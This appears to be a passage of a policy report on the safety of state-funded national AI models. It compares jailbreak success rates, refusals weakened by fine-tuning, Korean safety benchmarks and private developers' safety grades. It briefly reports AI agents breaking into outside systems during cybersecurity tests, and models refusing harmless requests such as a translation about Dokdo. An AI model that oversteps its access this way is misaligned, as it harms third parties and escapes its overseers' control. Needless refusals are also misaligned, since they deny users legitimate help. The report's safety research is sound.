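| How the team made them | Teacher model with written specifications, then filtering | Not disclosed |
| Safety in later training | Reinforcement learning, in later stages | Preference learning, in the final stage |
| Number of safety prompts in later training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
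| Red-teaming exercise | Internal event and prompts by staff | Not disclosed |
| Result on the developer's own test | Attack success of 12.1%, or 33.9% with reasoning | 96.1% safe answers |
| Result on a public safety test | Not disclosed | 89.9% safe answers on WildJailbreak |
| Rate of needless refusals | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safety tests by outsiders | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
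| Safety staff or spending | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

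## Independent safety tests of national models

Neither SK Telecom nor LG published a safety result from an outside body, but university groups and a Korean public institute have run their own tests on models they could download or use online. Few of those models had public funding, so the results are better evidence of how safe the models are than of whether state funding affected their safety.

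### Ten models in six languages

Chae and colleagues, at Seoul National University, tested the common assumptions that sovereign models understand their home country better than foreign models do and that they meet basic safety standards. They chose ten models, all released in 2024, and six languages: English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8B, served as the baseline.

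For the cultural part, the models answered 787 multiple-choice questions, many from citizenship tests and school or civil service exams. GPT-4o scored highest in every language except Chinese, where Alibaba's Qwen2 models did best. Naver's HyperClovaX got 72 per cent of the Korean questions right, and GPT-4o got 88 per cent. On average the models scored 77 per cent in their home language and 65 per cent in the others, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.108).

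Two of the ten models are adaptations of Llama3-8B. SCBX, a Thai financial group, made Typhoon, and AI Sweden, which the paper calls a national research centre, made a Nordic model. Neither beat Llama on the questions in its own language. Typhoon scored 45.8 per cent in Thai against Llama's 47.1, and the Nordic model got about one fewer Norwegian question right than Llama. Native speakers, only two for each language, also rated longer answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The Thai speakers found Typhoon's Thai far more fluent than Llama's (3.0 against 1.0), but the Norwegian speakers rated the Nordic model's Norwegian below Llama's.

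The ten harmful requests in the safety test covered crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. Chae and colleagues gave each model the requests first as written and then in the 750 jailbreak versions. They tested nine models, leaving out GPT-4o and HyperClovaX and adding the larger Llama3-70B.

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Harmful answers to plain requests | Attack success rate with jailbreaks |
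|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta | From scratch | 1 of 10 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta | From scratch | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | From scratch | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon | SCBX | Llama3-8B | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG | From scratch | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral AI | From scratch | 2 of 10 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | From scratch | 0 of 10 | 61.5% |
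| Nordic | AI Sweden | Llama3-8B | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral AI | From scratch | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |

Chae and colleagues describe the two adapted models as failing two to three times as often as Llama3-8B, but by their own counts the Thai model failed 2.2 times as often and the Nordic model 4.5 times as often. The Nordic model also gave harmful answers to half of the requests made without a jailbreak.

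### Many weak models, hardly any public money

Chae and colleagues conclude that developers of sovereign models have often missed even the most basic safety standards. They contrast Llama with models that failed in 32 to 74 per cent of cases, which they describe as coming from smaller companies known mainly at home. The table supports their conclusion better than it supports this contrast, because the models at the two ends of that range come from Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, and Mistral, which sells its models internationally.

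The test is even less informative about state funding. AI Sweden is the only developer in the table that the paper presents as a national institution. LG released Exaone3 a year before the Korean programme began, and the rest are private companies. AI Sweden's Nordic model came second to last, just ahead of a small model from privately financed Mistral. It should have stood out from the others if public money were the main cause of weak safeguards.

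Size doesn't explain the results either. The larger Qwen2 model failed almost twice as often as the smaller one, while the larger Mistral model failed less often than the smaller one.

The 750 outputs also come from only ten requests, which are not equally dangerous. Two ask for an essay defending past colonialism or slavery, which a teacher might set as a debating exercise, and they account for 150 outputs per model. Suppose the Nordic model and Typhoon, the Thai model, failed on all 150 and Llama3-8B on none. On the other 600, the Nordic model would still have failed at least 63.5 per cent of the time and Llama at most 19.5 per cent. Typhoon's rate could have been as low as 17.5 per cent, slightly below Llama's. Even under this extreme assumption, the Nordic model does worse than Llama, but the evidence that Typhoon does worse is much weaker.

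The results are more uncertain because Chae and colleagues print the safety requests only in English, although people use Typhoon mainly in Thai. They also don't state whether a person or a program judged the answers.

### How harmless training data can weaken refusals

During fine-tuning, each example changes a model's parameters slightly so that the example's answer becomes more likely. A typical local-language dataset consists of ordinary requests and helpful answers, with few or no refusals. Training on it does little or nothing to reinforce refusals, so they can become rarer while the team sees only that the model's Thai is improving. Qi and colleagues described this problem in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Chae and colleagues interpret their own results as confirming it.

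Another possible explanation for the Thai and Nordic results is that the teams may have added too little safety training of their own, rather than damaged Meta's. Meta publishes Llama 3 both as a pre-trained model and as a finished assistant. Chae and colleagues measured the finished assistant, but they don't specify which version the two teams started from. If a team started from the pre-trained version, it had little safety training to lose.

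Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, avoided this ambiguity by measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests without jailbreaks and used Qwen3Guard, an automatic safety judge, to rate the answers. The table gives averages over three training runs, with changes in percentage points.

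| Language | Unsafe answers before | Change in unsafe answers | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | −10.3 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | −8.1 |
| Swahili (not in the training data) | 6.2% | +0.3 | −9.3 |

The rate in Korean more than tripled, to 17.9 per cent, while the rise in English was too small to distinguish from chance. A team that checked its model only in English could therefore miss most of the damage. Without the Korean examples, the Korean rate still rose to about 18 per cent. Random changes to the parameters, as large as those from the training, had no detectable effect, so the content of the training seems to matter.

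In a second experiment, closer to what a national developer does, Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarise news articles. It became clearly better at summarising, but unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. A team could therefore meet its target for a local-language task and make its model less safe in the same training run.

However, the automatic judge overstated the problem. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read samples of the answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found a rise, but only about 40 to 75 per cent as large as the judge's. One of the authors, also reading blind, found none. The judge also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless questions after the training, probably in part because the model's writing style had changed.

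This warning applies to every test in this field that relies on an automatic judge. If a judge had exaggerated Chae and colleagues' results by as much as the most sceptical of the three outside readers suggests, Typhoon's true rate would be about 23 per cent and the Nordic model's about 38 per cent, both still worse than Llama's 15.6 per cent. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the same error would occur with other models and jailbreaks.

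The remedy may be cheap. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 refusals written by the original model and added five copies of each to the training data. This reduced the rise in Korean more than a specialised training method did, although the model then refused more harmless requests. A team that adapts an existing model can therefore hardly blame this fault on a lack of money. It has to know that the problem exists, test in its own language, and have someone who can judge the answers. Tiny Aya is a small model and the training was brief, so a national developer that uses millions of local documents might need a stronger remedy.

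### A foreign base or training from scratch

In Chae and colleagues' tests, the two adapted models failed in 52 per cent of cases on average, and the three small models that Alibaba, LG and Mistral trained from scratch in 47 per cent. The difference means little with so few models, and failure rates vary far more within each group than between the two. These results don't support the idea, which the fine-tuning studies might suggest, that training from scratch is safer because the developer has no inherited safeguards to damage.

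A team that adapts a finished assistant should compare it with the original on the same harmful requests, in every language it serves. If the adapted model responds less safely, the team's own training caused the decline. A team that starts from scratch has no original to compare with, so it has to decide for itself what counts as safe enough. The Korean programme requires teams to take this harder route, which makes outside tests of its models especially useful.

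### The Korean government's tests

On 29 December 2025, the Korean science ministry published the results of its first safety evaluation of a Korean multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks. *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Korea AI Safety Institute and TTA, a Korean standards body, carried out the test with the ministry.

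The result favours Kakao but is weak evidence about national models. Kakao was not one of the five teams in the national programme. Both foreign models dated from 2024, so Kakao had over a year longer to learn from other developers' safety work. The ministry also wanted to show that Korea could test advanced models with its own tools, and a first trial of new tools is a poor basis for ranking models precisely.

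The institute has since become much busier. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). But Korea had no procedure for checking a model's safety before release, and no Korean model had gone through such a check. The lack of pre-release checks matters most for models with open weights.

### ROK-FORTRESS and the national programme's models

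*ROK-FORTRESS*, a paper by researchers at the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, provides the best outside evidence on models from the Korean programme. It tests 14 models, including LG's K-EXAONE and Upstage's Solar Open, both built for the programme. It also covers models from Naver and Kakao.

Their risk score takes account of how serious a harmful answer is. Each of the benchmark's yes-or-no questions about an answer, such as whether it explains how to obtain a restricted material, has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how dangerous the information would be. If *wᵢ* is the weight of question *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the risk of an answer is

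Σ*wᵢyᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

A safe refusal counts as zero risk. A model's score is its average risk over all tasks, multiplied by 100. Scores ranged from 6 to 51.

| Model | Developer's place in the national programme | Risk score | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | Upstage, still competing | Low | About 19%, the highest of all 14 |
| K-EXAONE | LG, still competing | Above the median | Low |
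| HyperCLOVA X Seed | Naver, removed in January 2026 | Above the median | Low |
| Kanana 2 | Kakao, not one of the five teams | Above the median | Low |

The paper's detailed analysis contradicts its conclusion that Korean models consistently strike a favourable balance between safety and usefulness. Solar Open is so cautious that it refuses almost one in five harmless requests, while the other three Korean models are more helpful but give more dangerous answers. DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen, whose weights are also public, likewise tend to be riskier but refuse fewer harmless requests.

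The contest's scoring gave teams more reason to avoid refusing too much than to avoid refusing too little. LG's K-EXAONE fits that incentive, but Upstage produced the opposite result under the same rules. Kakao, which applied for the programme but was not among the five teams selected, produced a model much like LG's without facing the contest's scoring. A company's own choices therefore seem to matter at least as much as the ministry's scoring.

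The three above-median results could be too favourable. The testers refined their attacks by testing them on American models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, so the wording may suit those models' weaknesses better than K-EXAONE's. HyperCLOVA X was both a model under test and one of the three automatic judges, but the other two judges could outvote it, and the panel agreed fairly well with human markers.

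One advantage of the Korean models was that they did not comply noticeably more often in Korean than in English. When the researchers removed the jailbreaks and made the same requests in a sentence or two, five open-weight models from foreign companies complied more often in Korean, by 6 points on average. K-EXAONE and Solar Open behaved about the same in both languages, while HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean. For a Korean hospital that wants to run an open model on its own computers, this is an argument for choosing a domestic one.

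### KSAFE-MM and images

Attackers can also hide a harmful request in a picture. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 14,135 Korean examples that combine text with images. One part adapts general risks, such as weapons and fraud, from an existing English test. The other covers risks rooted in Korean society, including false claims about the democratic uprising of May 1980, and frames most of its questions as jailbreak attempts.

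The researchers tested twelve models, including three Korean ones made by SK Telecom, Naver and NC AI. All three companies were already in the national programme or later competed in it. These three models are older than the ones the teams presented in December 2025, so the results show roughly where the companies stood when public support began.

| Model | Attack success, general risks | Attack success, Korean risks | Refusals, Korean risks |
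|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 4.0 VL Light (SK Telecom) | 61.6% | 43.0% | 2.0% |
| VARCO-VISION 2.0 (NC AI) | 42.9% | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK (Naver) | 29.4% | 10.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 44.7% | 48.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (Alibaba) | 35.1% | 23.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 13.3% | 14.5% | 41.9% |

SK Telecom's model was by far the worst of the twelve models on general risks. Naver's was the safest on Korean risks, partly because it refused requests very often. When asked to translate some remarks about Dokdo, an island group that Korea and Japan both claim, and explain why the remarks were controversial, a model in the study declined because a translation might lead to international conflict. The researchers count this as a fault, since a safe and useful answer was possible.

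SK Telecom's poor result fits the high failure rate it later reported for A.X K1, its first model for the programme. The company was therefore weak on safety both before it had the government's GPUs and shortly after, so public money can't be the original cause of the weakness. Public money could still have delayed the improvement that came with A.X K2.

There are two reasons to treat the study's results with caution. KT, a telecoms company that competes directly with SK Telecom, paid for half of the research and employs some of its authors. There is no sign that this affected the scores, and KT has published the dataset for other researchers to check. The scoring also leans towards finding harm, because an answer counted as harmful if either of two automatic judges flagged it. In a check of 300 answers, the automatic scoring agreed with human markers 81 per cent of the time.

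### Agreement and conflict between the tests

ROK-FORTRESS and KSAFE-MM both find that low risk often comes with many refusals, as it does for Solar Open, HyperCLOVA X THINK and GPT-5 nano. A ministry that looked only at attack success would reward a model that refuses half the questions it is asked, while relying on user ratings alone would favor SK Telecom's earlier model.

The two benchmarks give seemingly conflicting results for Naver's HyperCLOVA X. It gives more dangerous answers than most models in ROK-FORTRESS but is the safest on Korean risks in KSAFE-MM. This is partly because the researchers tested different versions under the same brand name. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, and a developer can be very careful about those that embarrass it at home but less careful about weapons. KSAFE-MM includes disputed history and hate speech, while ROK-FORTRESS concentrates on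 weapons, terrorism and crime.

ROK-FORTRESS and KSAFE-MM also report different results for Korean content in general. In ROK-FORTRESS, writing an attack in Korean lowered the average risk score by about 10 points compared with English, and replacing American places and institutions with Korean ones lowered it by about another 4. In KSAFE-MM, adapting questions to Korean culture made one Qwen model 2.7 points more vulnerable. The ROK-FORTRESS result comes largely from attacks that became less effective when translated, as the short requests without jailbreaks showed, so it does not show that Korean users are safer.

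Kanana's safety results depend heavily on which models it is compared with. An earlier version beat two foreign models from 2024 in the ministry's test, and Kanana 2 then had above-median risk among models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both results can be accurate. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reports that two small Kanana-2 models again came first among models of similar size in Kakao's own tests.

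The same studies include some evidence on languages that matter to developers in India and Southeast Asia, although it comes from general multilingual models. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of unsafe answers by 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, even though the training data contained none of these languages. These figures rely on the automatic judge alone, and nobody checked how well it works in the three languages.

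ROK-FORTRESS also repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models. Unsafe answers were only slightly more common in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in widely used languages, at 24.5 against 22.2 per cent. But the gap was 17.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 9.4 for a small Exaone model. A public developer with a modest budget is more likely to adapt a small model like these than to match the leading ones, so its safeguards will probably be weaker in the languages it wants to serve.

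A better test of public funding would follow the same companies over time. Chae and colleagues measured an LG model from before the national programme, and outsiders can download K-EXAONE, which LG built with the programme's help. Researchers could give both models, along with an older and a newer version of Kakao's Kanana, the same new set of harmful and harmless requests in Korean. If LG improved less than Kakao, that would be some evidence that the programme held safety work back. If LG improved more, the shortfall in its first programme model would be easier to attribute to a late start. Two companies are a small sample, so adding Upstage, Naver and SK Telecom would make the comparison more convincing.

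## Comparison with private developers and with the size of the risk

Several national models did badly in outside tests, but so did some privately funded models. A shortfall in safety work is evidence against public funding only if private developers of similar size and ability do more. Whether either group does enough depends on how much harm its models could cause.

### How private developers score

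The newest broad comparison of private developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded this evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

In the table, "risk assessment" covers testing by outsiders and tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, real incidents and similar evidence. The last column shows whether the company has published a safety framework of the kind promised in Seoul.

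| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | No |
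| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The first three companies also make most of the world's strongest models. Their scores average 2.3, compared with 0.8 for the other six. The six are the fairer comparison for a national developer because they are also trying to catch up. A national developer with weak safety work would not stand out among them.

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are especially relevant because they publish open weights, as most national developers do. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess in these companies' testing for dangerous abilities, although they praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about how its models misbehave. Compared with these four, SK Telecom and LG don't look unusually secretive, since both published jailbreak results for their models.

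Mistral also broke its Seoul promise, since the institute found no safety framework almost sixteen months after the February 2025 deadline.

The grades are limited evidence. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and four of the nine didn't answer its survey. One of the six graded areas concerns plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which matters little for a small national model. But DeepSeek and Mistral would still have low grades without that area, since neither got better than a D− in any area.

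A company's grade is also a poor guide to how its models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba have almost the same score, but attackers succeeded two to three times as often against Z.ai's model as against Alibaba's in SK Telecom's test.

More importantly, the institute did not grade any developer of a national model or any company as small as Motif. The index can show that private funding often goes with weak safety work, but not what a privately funded company of Motif's size would have done.

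### Private funding is no clean standard

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged to pause if their models approached certain dangers, but the Future of Life Institute found that even these leading companies have all weakened or dropped their pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

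The race models predict this for developers near the front but not for those far behind, yet the lowest grades went to companies behind the leaders. Those companies may never have built up much safety work. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Linagora made the opposite decision with Lucie. But OpenAI had other models to sell while it waited. A team with one model and a fixed date for its next evaluation would find it much harder to hold that model back, whether a ministry or an impatient investor funded it.

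The best-graded companies also had serious failures the same summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. The grades don't reflect these incidents because they happened after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

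Despite these failures, the leading laboratories almost certainly do far more safety work than national developers. But their models can also do far more damage, so a laboratory can lead on safety spending and still underinvest relative to its risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that work on responsible AI is growing unevenly and not keeping pace with deployment. A ministry that asked its developers only to match private practice would therefore be setting a low standard, particularly if it chose Mistral or DeepSeek as the benchmark.

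### What else could explain a gap

If national developers turn out to do less on safety than private ones, there are at least five possible explanations other than grant rules or prestige, and each fits some cases better than others.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | SEA-LION's smaller models | Falcon, whose owner rented thousands of GPUs |
| Few specialists | Motif, with about 30 developers | BLOOM, with more than 1,200 registered members |
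| Little safety data in the language | Lao and Khmer | Korean, in which K-EXAONE and Solar Open were no weaker than in English |
| Academic purpose | BLOOM | LLM-jp, whose institute started a shared safety benchmark |
| Open release | BLOOM, which relied on a licence | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is open and resists most jailbreaks |

Good safety tests have a fixed cost, so they take up a larger share of a small project's budget. Lu and colleagues list about 6 million GPU hours for Apertus, 76,160 for a SEA-LION model with 70 billion parameters, and 1,350 for one with 9 billion. At €2 per GPU hour, that is about €12 million, €150,000 and €2,700. A hypothetical €100,000 set of safety tests would add less than 1 per cent to the computing cost of Apertus and about two-thirds to that of the larger SEA-LION model, and it would cost 37 times as much as training the smaller one. A small state-funded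 team that skips such tests may be making the same decision as any private start-up.

Each new version of a model also needs new safety tests. Lu and colleagues note that the large commercial providers replace their models within months to about a year. A national developer that wants to keep up needs to test just as often, with fewer people.

Those people are hard to find. Lu and colleagues count red teaming among the skills a developer needs, and describe a "talent war" in which the best engineers earn as much as professional athletes. Losing one lead architect can delay a project by months or years. A public institute bound by civil service pay is probably at a disadvantage in hiring. But a private start-up in Seoul or Bengaluru faces the same competition, so the shortage doesn't distinguish public from private developers very well. It also doesn't explain the case of xAI, which had billions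 of dollars to hire people.

The language explanation is easy to check. If missing data is the cause, a developer's model should be safer in English than in the local language, and foreign models should show a similar difference. For the 70-billion-parameter model, SEA-LION's developers had 4.5 million instruction examples spread across several Southeast Asian languages, compared with 12.3 million in English. A shortage of data is a much weaker excuse for developers of Korean or French models.

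An academic purpose can reduce or increase attention to safety. Researchers who want to study a model may leave out refusals because they interfere with the work, but researchers also have no sales target to meet. SEA-LION's first version was a proof of concept, meant to teach a team in Singapore how to build a language model, so it would make little sense to judge it by the standards of a consumer product.

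OpenAI trained refusals into gpt-oss-120b, although developers who release open weights may think this is wasted effort because anyone can train them out. Removing refusals takes some skill and time, and most people who download a model will use it without modifying it.

### The comparison that would settle it

To isolate the effect of state funding, researchers would need to compare pairs of developers that differ in little except funding. The two should have a similar number of staff, work in the same language, and release their models in the same way at about the same time. Both should also start from scratch, or both adapt an existing model. The researchers would also need to know how many staff hours each developer spent on safety, and how each model performed on a secret test that counts both harmful answers and needless refusals.

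The available pairs are imperfect. LG and Kakao work in the same country and language, but Kakao's recent models are much smaller than LG's K-EXAONE. Apertus could be compared with Olmo 3.1, an open research model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit founded with private money. But Olmo 3.1 has 32 billion parameters to Apertus's 70 billion, took less than a quarter of the GPU hours to train, and isn't built around Swiss needs.

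A simple comparison of averages would also need far more models than exist. Chae and colleagues measured attack success rates for nine models, and those rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 80 developers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Detecting a difference of 20 points would still take about 20 in each group.

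Following the same developers over time, as LG's and Kakao's models would allow, needs fewer of them. Let *A₁* and *A₂* be a funded company's attack success rates before and after it joined a programme, and *B₁* and *B₂* those of an unfunded company on the same dates. The estimated effect of the programme is

(*A₂* − *A₁*) − (*B₂* − *B₁*)

Suppose the funded company's rate fell from 60 to 35 per cent, and the unfunded company's from 55 to 20. The funded company improved by 25 points and the unfunded one by 35, so the programme would appear to have held safety back by 10 points. The Korean programme could therefore have held safety back even though LG and SK Telecom made large and encouraging improvements. If such changes had a standard deviation of only 10 points, 16 developers in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect.

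Selection could still bias the results, because ministries pick the teams they think are best, and a strong team might have improved faster even without support. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing applicants that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it. India's programme is the most suitable for this comparison because it supports 20 proposals and the IT ministry presumably still has the applicants' scores.

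No published study seems to have made any of these comparisons. The Future of Life Institute covers only private companies, and the Korean tests that include both LG and Kakao cover only one point in time. Nobody therefore knows whether state funding increases or reduces safety work, and blaming it for a particular model's failures is a guess.

### Does a weaker model need less?

Even a perfect comparison with private developers wouldn't settle how much safety work national models need. Defenders of national models can argue that a weaker model needs less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, with some runs costing less than $50. A model that can't do this doesn't need the safeguards required for that ability.

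The argument is stronger if it counts only the harm a national model adds to what people could do without it. In July 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, only 4 points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Korean model Motif 3 scored 47 in August, so a criminal who wanted the most capable open model had no reason to choose it.

Criminals need a model that will answer their requests, and the leading models often won't. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic's safeguards flagged some requests as unsafe and passed them to an older model, which produced about 4 per cent of the output. No developer can redirect requests made to a downloaded copy of its model. A weaker open model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model with good safeguards.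 If every open-weight developer excuses its poor safeguards by pointing to the other developers, none of them has a reason to improve.

### Comparing 47 with 65

It is hard to measure how much weaker national models are, because the scores come from different versions of Artificial Analysis' index. Motif 3 scored 47 in August, which Kim reports was on version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the leading model 65 in November. Artificial Analysis changed the tests on 4 September and launched version 5 on 27 October, with five of its nine tests new or upgraded.

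| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading score | Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 4.1.1 | 63 | 47 |
| 1 September | Before 4.2 | 66 | 47 |
| 27 October | 5 | 58 | – |
| November | 5 | 65 | – |

A dash means that there is no comparable score for Motif 3. A change of test can lower a score substantially even when the model is no less capable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September but 53 on a later version of the test, according to a post by Artificial Analysis that the newsletter The Code reproduced.

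The fair comparison is therefore 47 with 63 in August, a gap of 16 points, which grew to 19 by 1 September when Anthropic released a better model. Subtracting 47 from 65 gives 18, which is nearly right, but only by accident. Motif 3 would probably score well below 47 on version 5. Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, lists a score of 33.6 for Motif 3 on an unnamed "previous version". If Fable 5.1 scored 53 on that same version, Motif 3 had 63 per cent of the leading score there, compared with 75 per cent in August. Whether a model meets a target such as Korea's 95 per cent of the world's best performance therefore depends heavily on which tests the ministry uses.

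Part of Motif's 47 may also reflect preparation for the tests in the index. AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas on benchmarks and sells data to improve them, called itself Motif 3's "sole data partner". It advertised the model's results on two tests that were then part of the index, as 서 (2026) reported in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*. Motif's chief executive replied that the data was meant to improve the model on a wide range of agent tasks and that the higher scores followed from that. Either explanation is evidence of Motif's priorities, because its one outside data supplier helped with agent tasks. Any safety data must have come from Motif's own staff or from public sources.

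Artificial Analysis has since moved towards private questions, which developers can't train on and which now make up 60 per cent of the index. Its co-founder denied that the September revision was related to Motif's elimination, according to 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*.

### A narrowing gap, or just a moving one

If national models are catching up, safety work that is adequate today will soon be too little. *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"* (서, 2026) reports that Motif said in July it was only three to five months behind the world's leaders. That was the company's own estimate in a press announcement, and newer evidence points the other way. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on version 5, where the best model with downloadable weights was 26 points behind. The new tests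 may be harder for open models, or the old ones may have made them look stronger than they were.

A model's ability to cause harm depends on what it can do, not on how far it trails the leading models, so the size of that gap is a poor measure of risk. If the leaders improve quickly, a national model can become more dangerous every year even as it falls further behind.

A better comparison would be with what the leading laboratories did when their models had the same abilities. If a Korean model in 2027 can do what the best American model could do in 2026, its developer could start from the tests and safeguards that the American company used then. Some of that work would be easier the second time, because the methods are public and software companies have had time to fix vulnerabilities. However, releasing the model's weights would require more caution than the American company needed.

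### Schools, offices and small languages

AI models can cause many harms without advanced capabilities. Lu and colleagues mention New York City's legal chatbot, which cost more than $600,000 and had to close after giving unreliable advice. A more capable model might have made fewer mistakes, so limited capability is a danger in this kind of use. Lu and colleagues recommend stricter alignment, logging, human oversight and outside audits where the stakes are higher.

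The value of safety work depends on how heavily a model is used, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a benefits office asks a national model a million questions a year, and 1 per cent of the answers contain errors that lose someone an average of €100. The expected harm is €1 million a year, so safety work that halved the error rate would be worth up to €500,000 a year. If researchers asked the same model only 10,000 questions a year, with the same error rate and average loss, the same work would be worth up to €5,000 a year. Governments that want their own departments to use domestic models, as India's does, are choosing the first situation.

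In schools, mistakes can also continue for longer before the developer hears of them, because pupils are less likely than civil servants to complain.

The argument about alternatives can also fail in some languages. If a national model such as SEA-LION writes the best Khmer or Lao, it may also write the most convincing fraudulent messages in those languages, whatever its rank on an English index. This objection is weaker for Korean or French, which the leading foreign models already handle well.

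### Weights that nobody can recall

In June 2026, the US government could make Anthropic withdraw its strongest models because Anthropic controlled the servers. No government could withdraw *Motif 3* that way, because anyone can download it from Hugging Face and run it with a few lines of code. The Korean ministry ended its support for Motif in August, so it can no longer use the next round of GPUs to make the company correct the model, which remains available.

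If a tester finds a dangerous fault one month after launch and the developer runs the model on its own servers, the developer can fix it at once, and the fault is in use for only one month. If people use downloaded copies for two years, the fault stays in use 24 times as long. A corrected version helps only those who install it, and people who find the fault useful will keep the old one. A weak national model with open weights may therefore need more testing before release than a somewhat stronger model that its developer can still change.

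## Funding conditions that could raise safety work

A ministry has the most influence over an open-weight model before release, while the developer still needs its next payment or loan of GPUs. The ministry could attach several kinds of conditions to that support. Most have some precedent in AI or genetics, but a developer could comply with each one without making its model safer.

### Set-asides and the genome precedent

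The best-known precedent for a set-aside (a reserved share of a budget) is the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the work at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. This research got 3 per cent of the NIH genome budget at first and 5 per cent from 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum. Other countries copied the idea, including the Netherlands, where the government reserved 4 per cent of the €189 million it gave to genomics in 2001.

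The programme's funding has lasted three decades, which is rare for a budget line that officials can cut every year. The programme had $1.57 million in 1990. *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), published by NHGRI, the NIH institute that now runs the programme, lists $23.53 million for 2023.

The share also stayed near the minimum, at between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent from 2018 to 2021. Watson had once suggested that it could reach 10 per cent by 1996, as Hanna (1995) recalls in *Society's Choices*. A ministry that starts with a low share may therefore struggle to raise it later.

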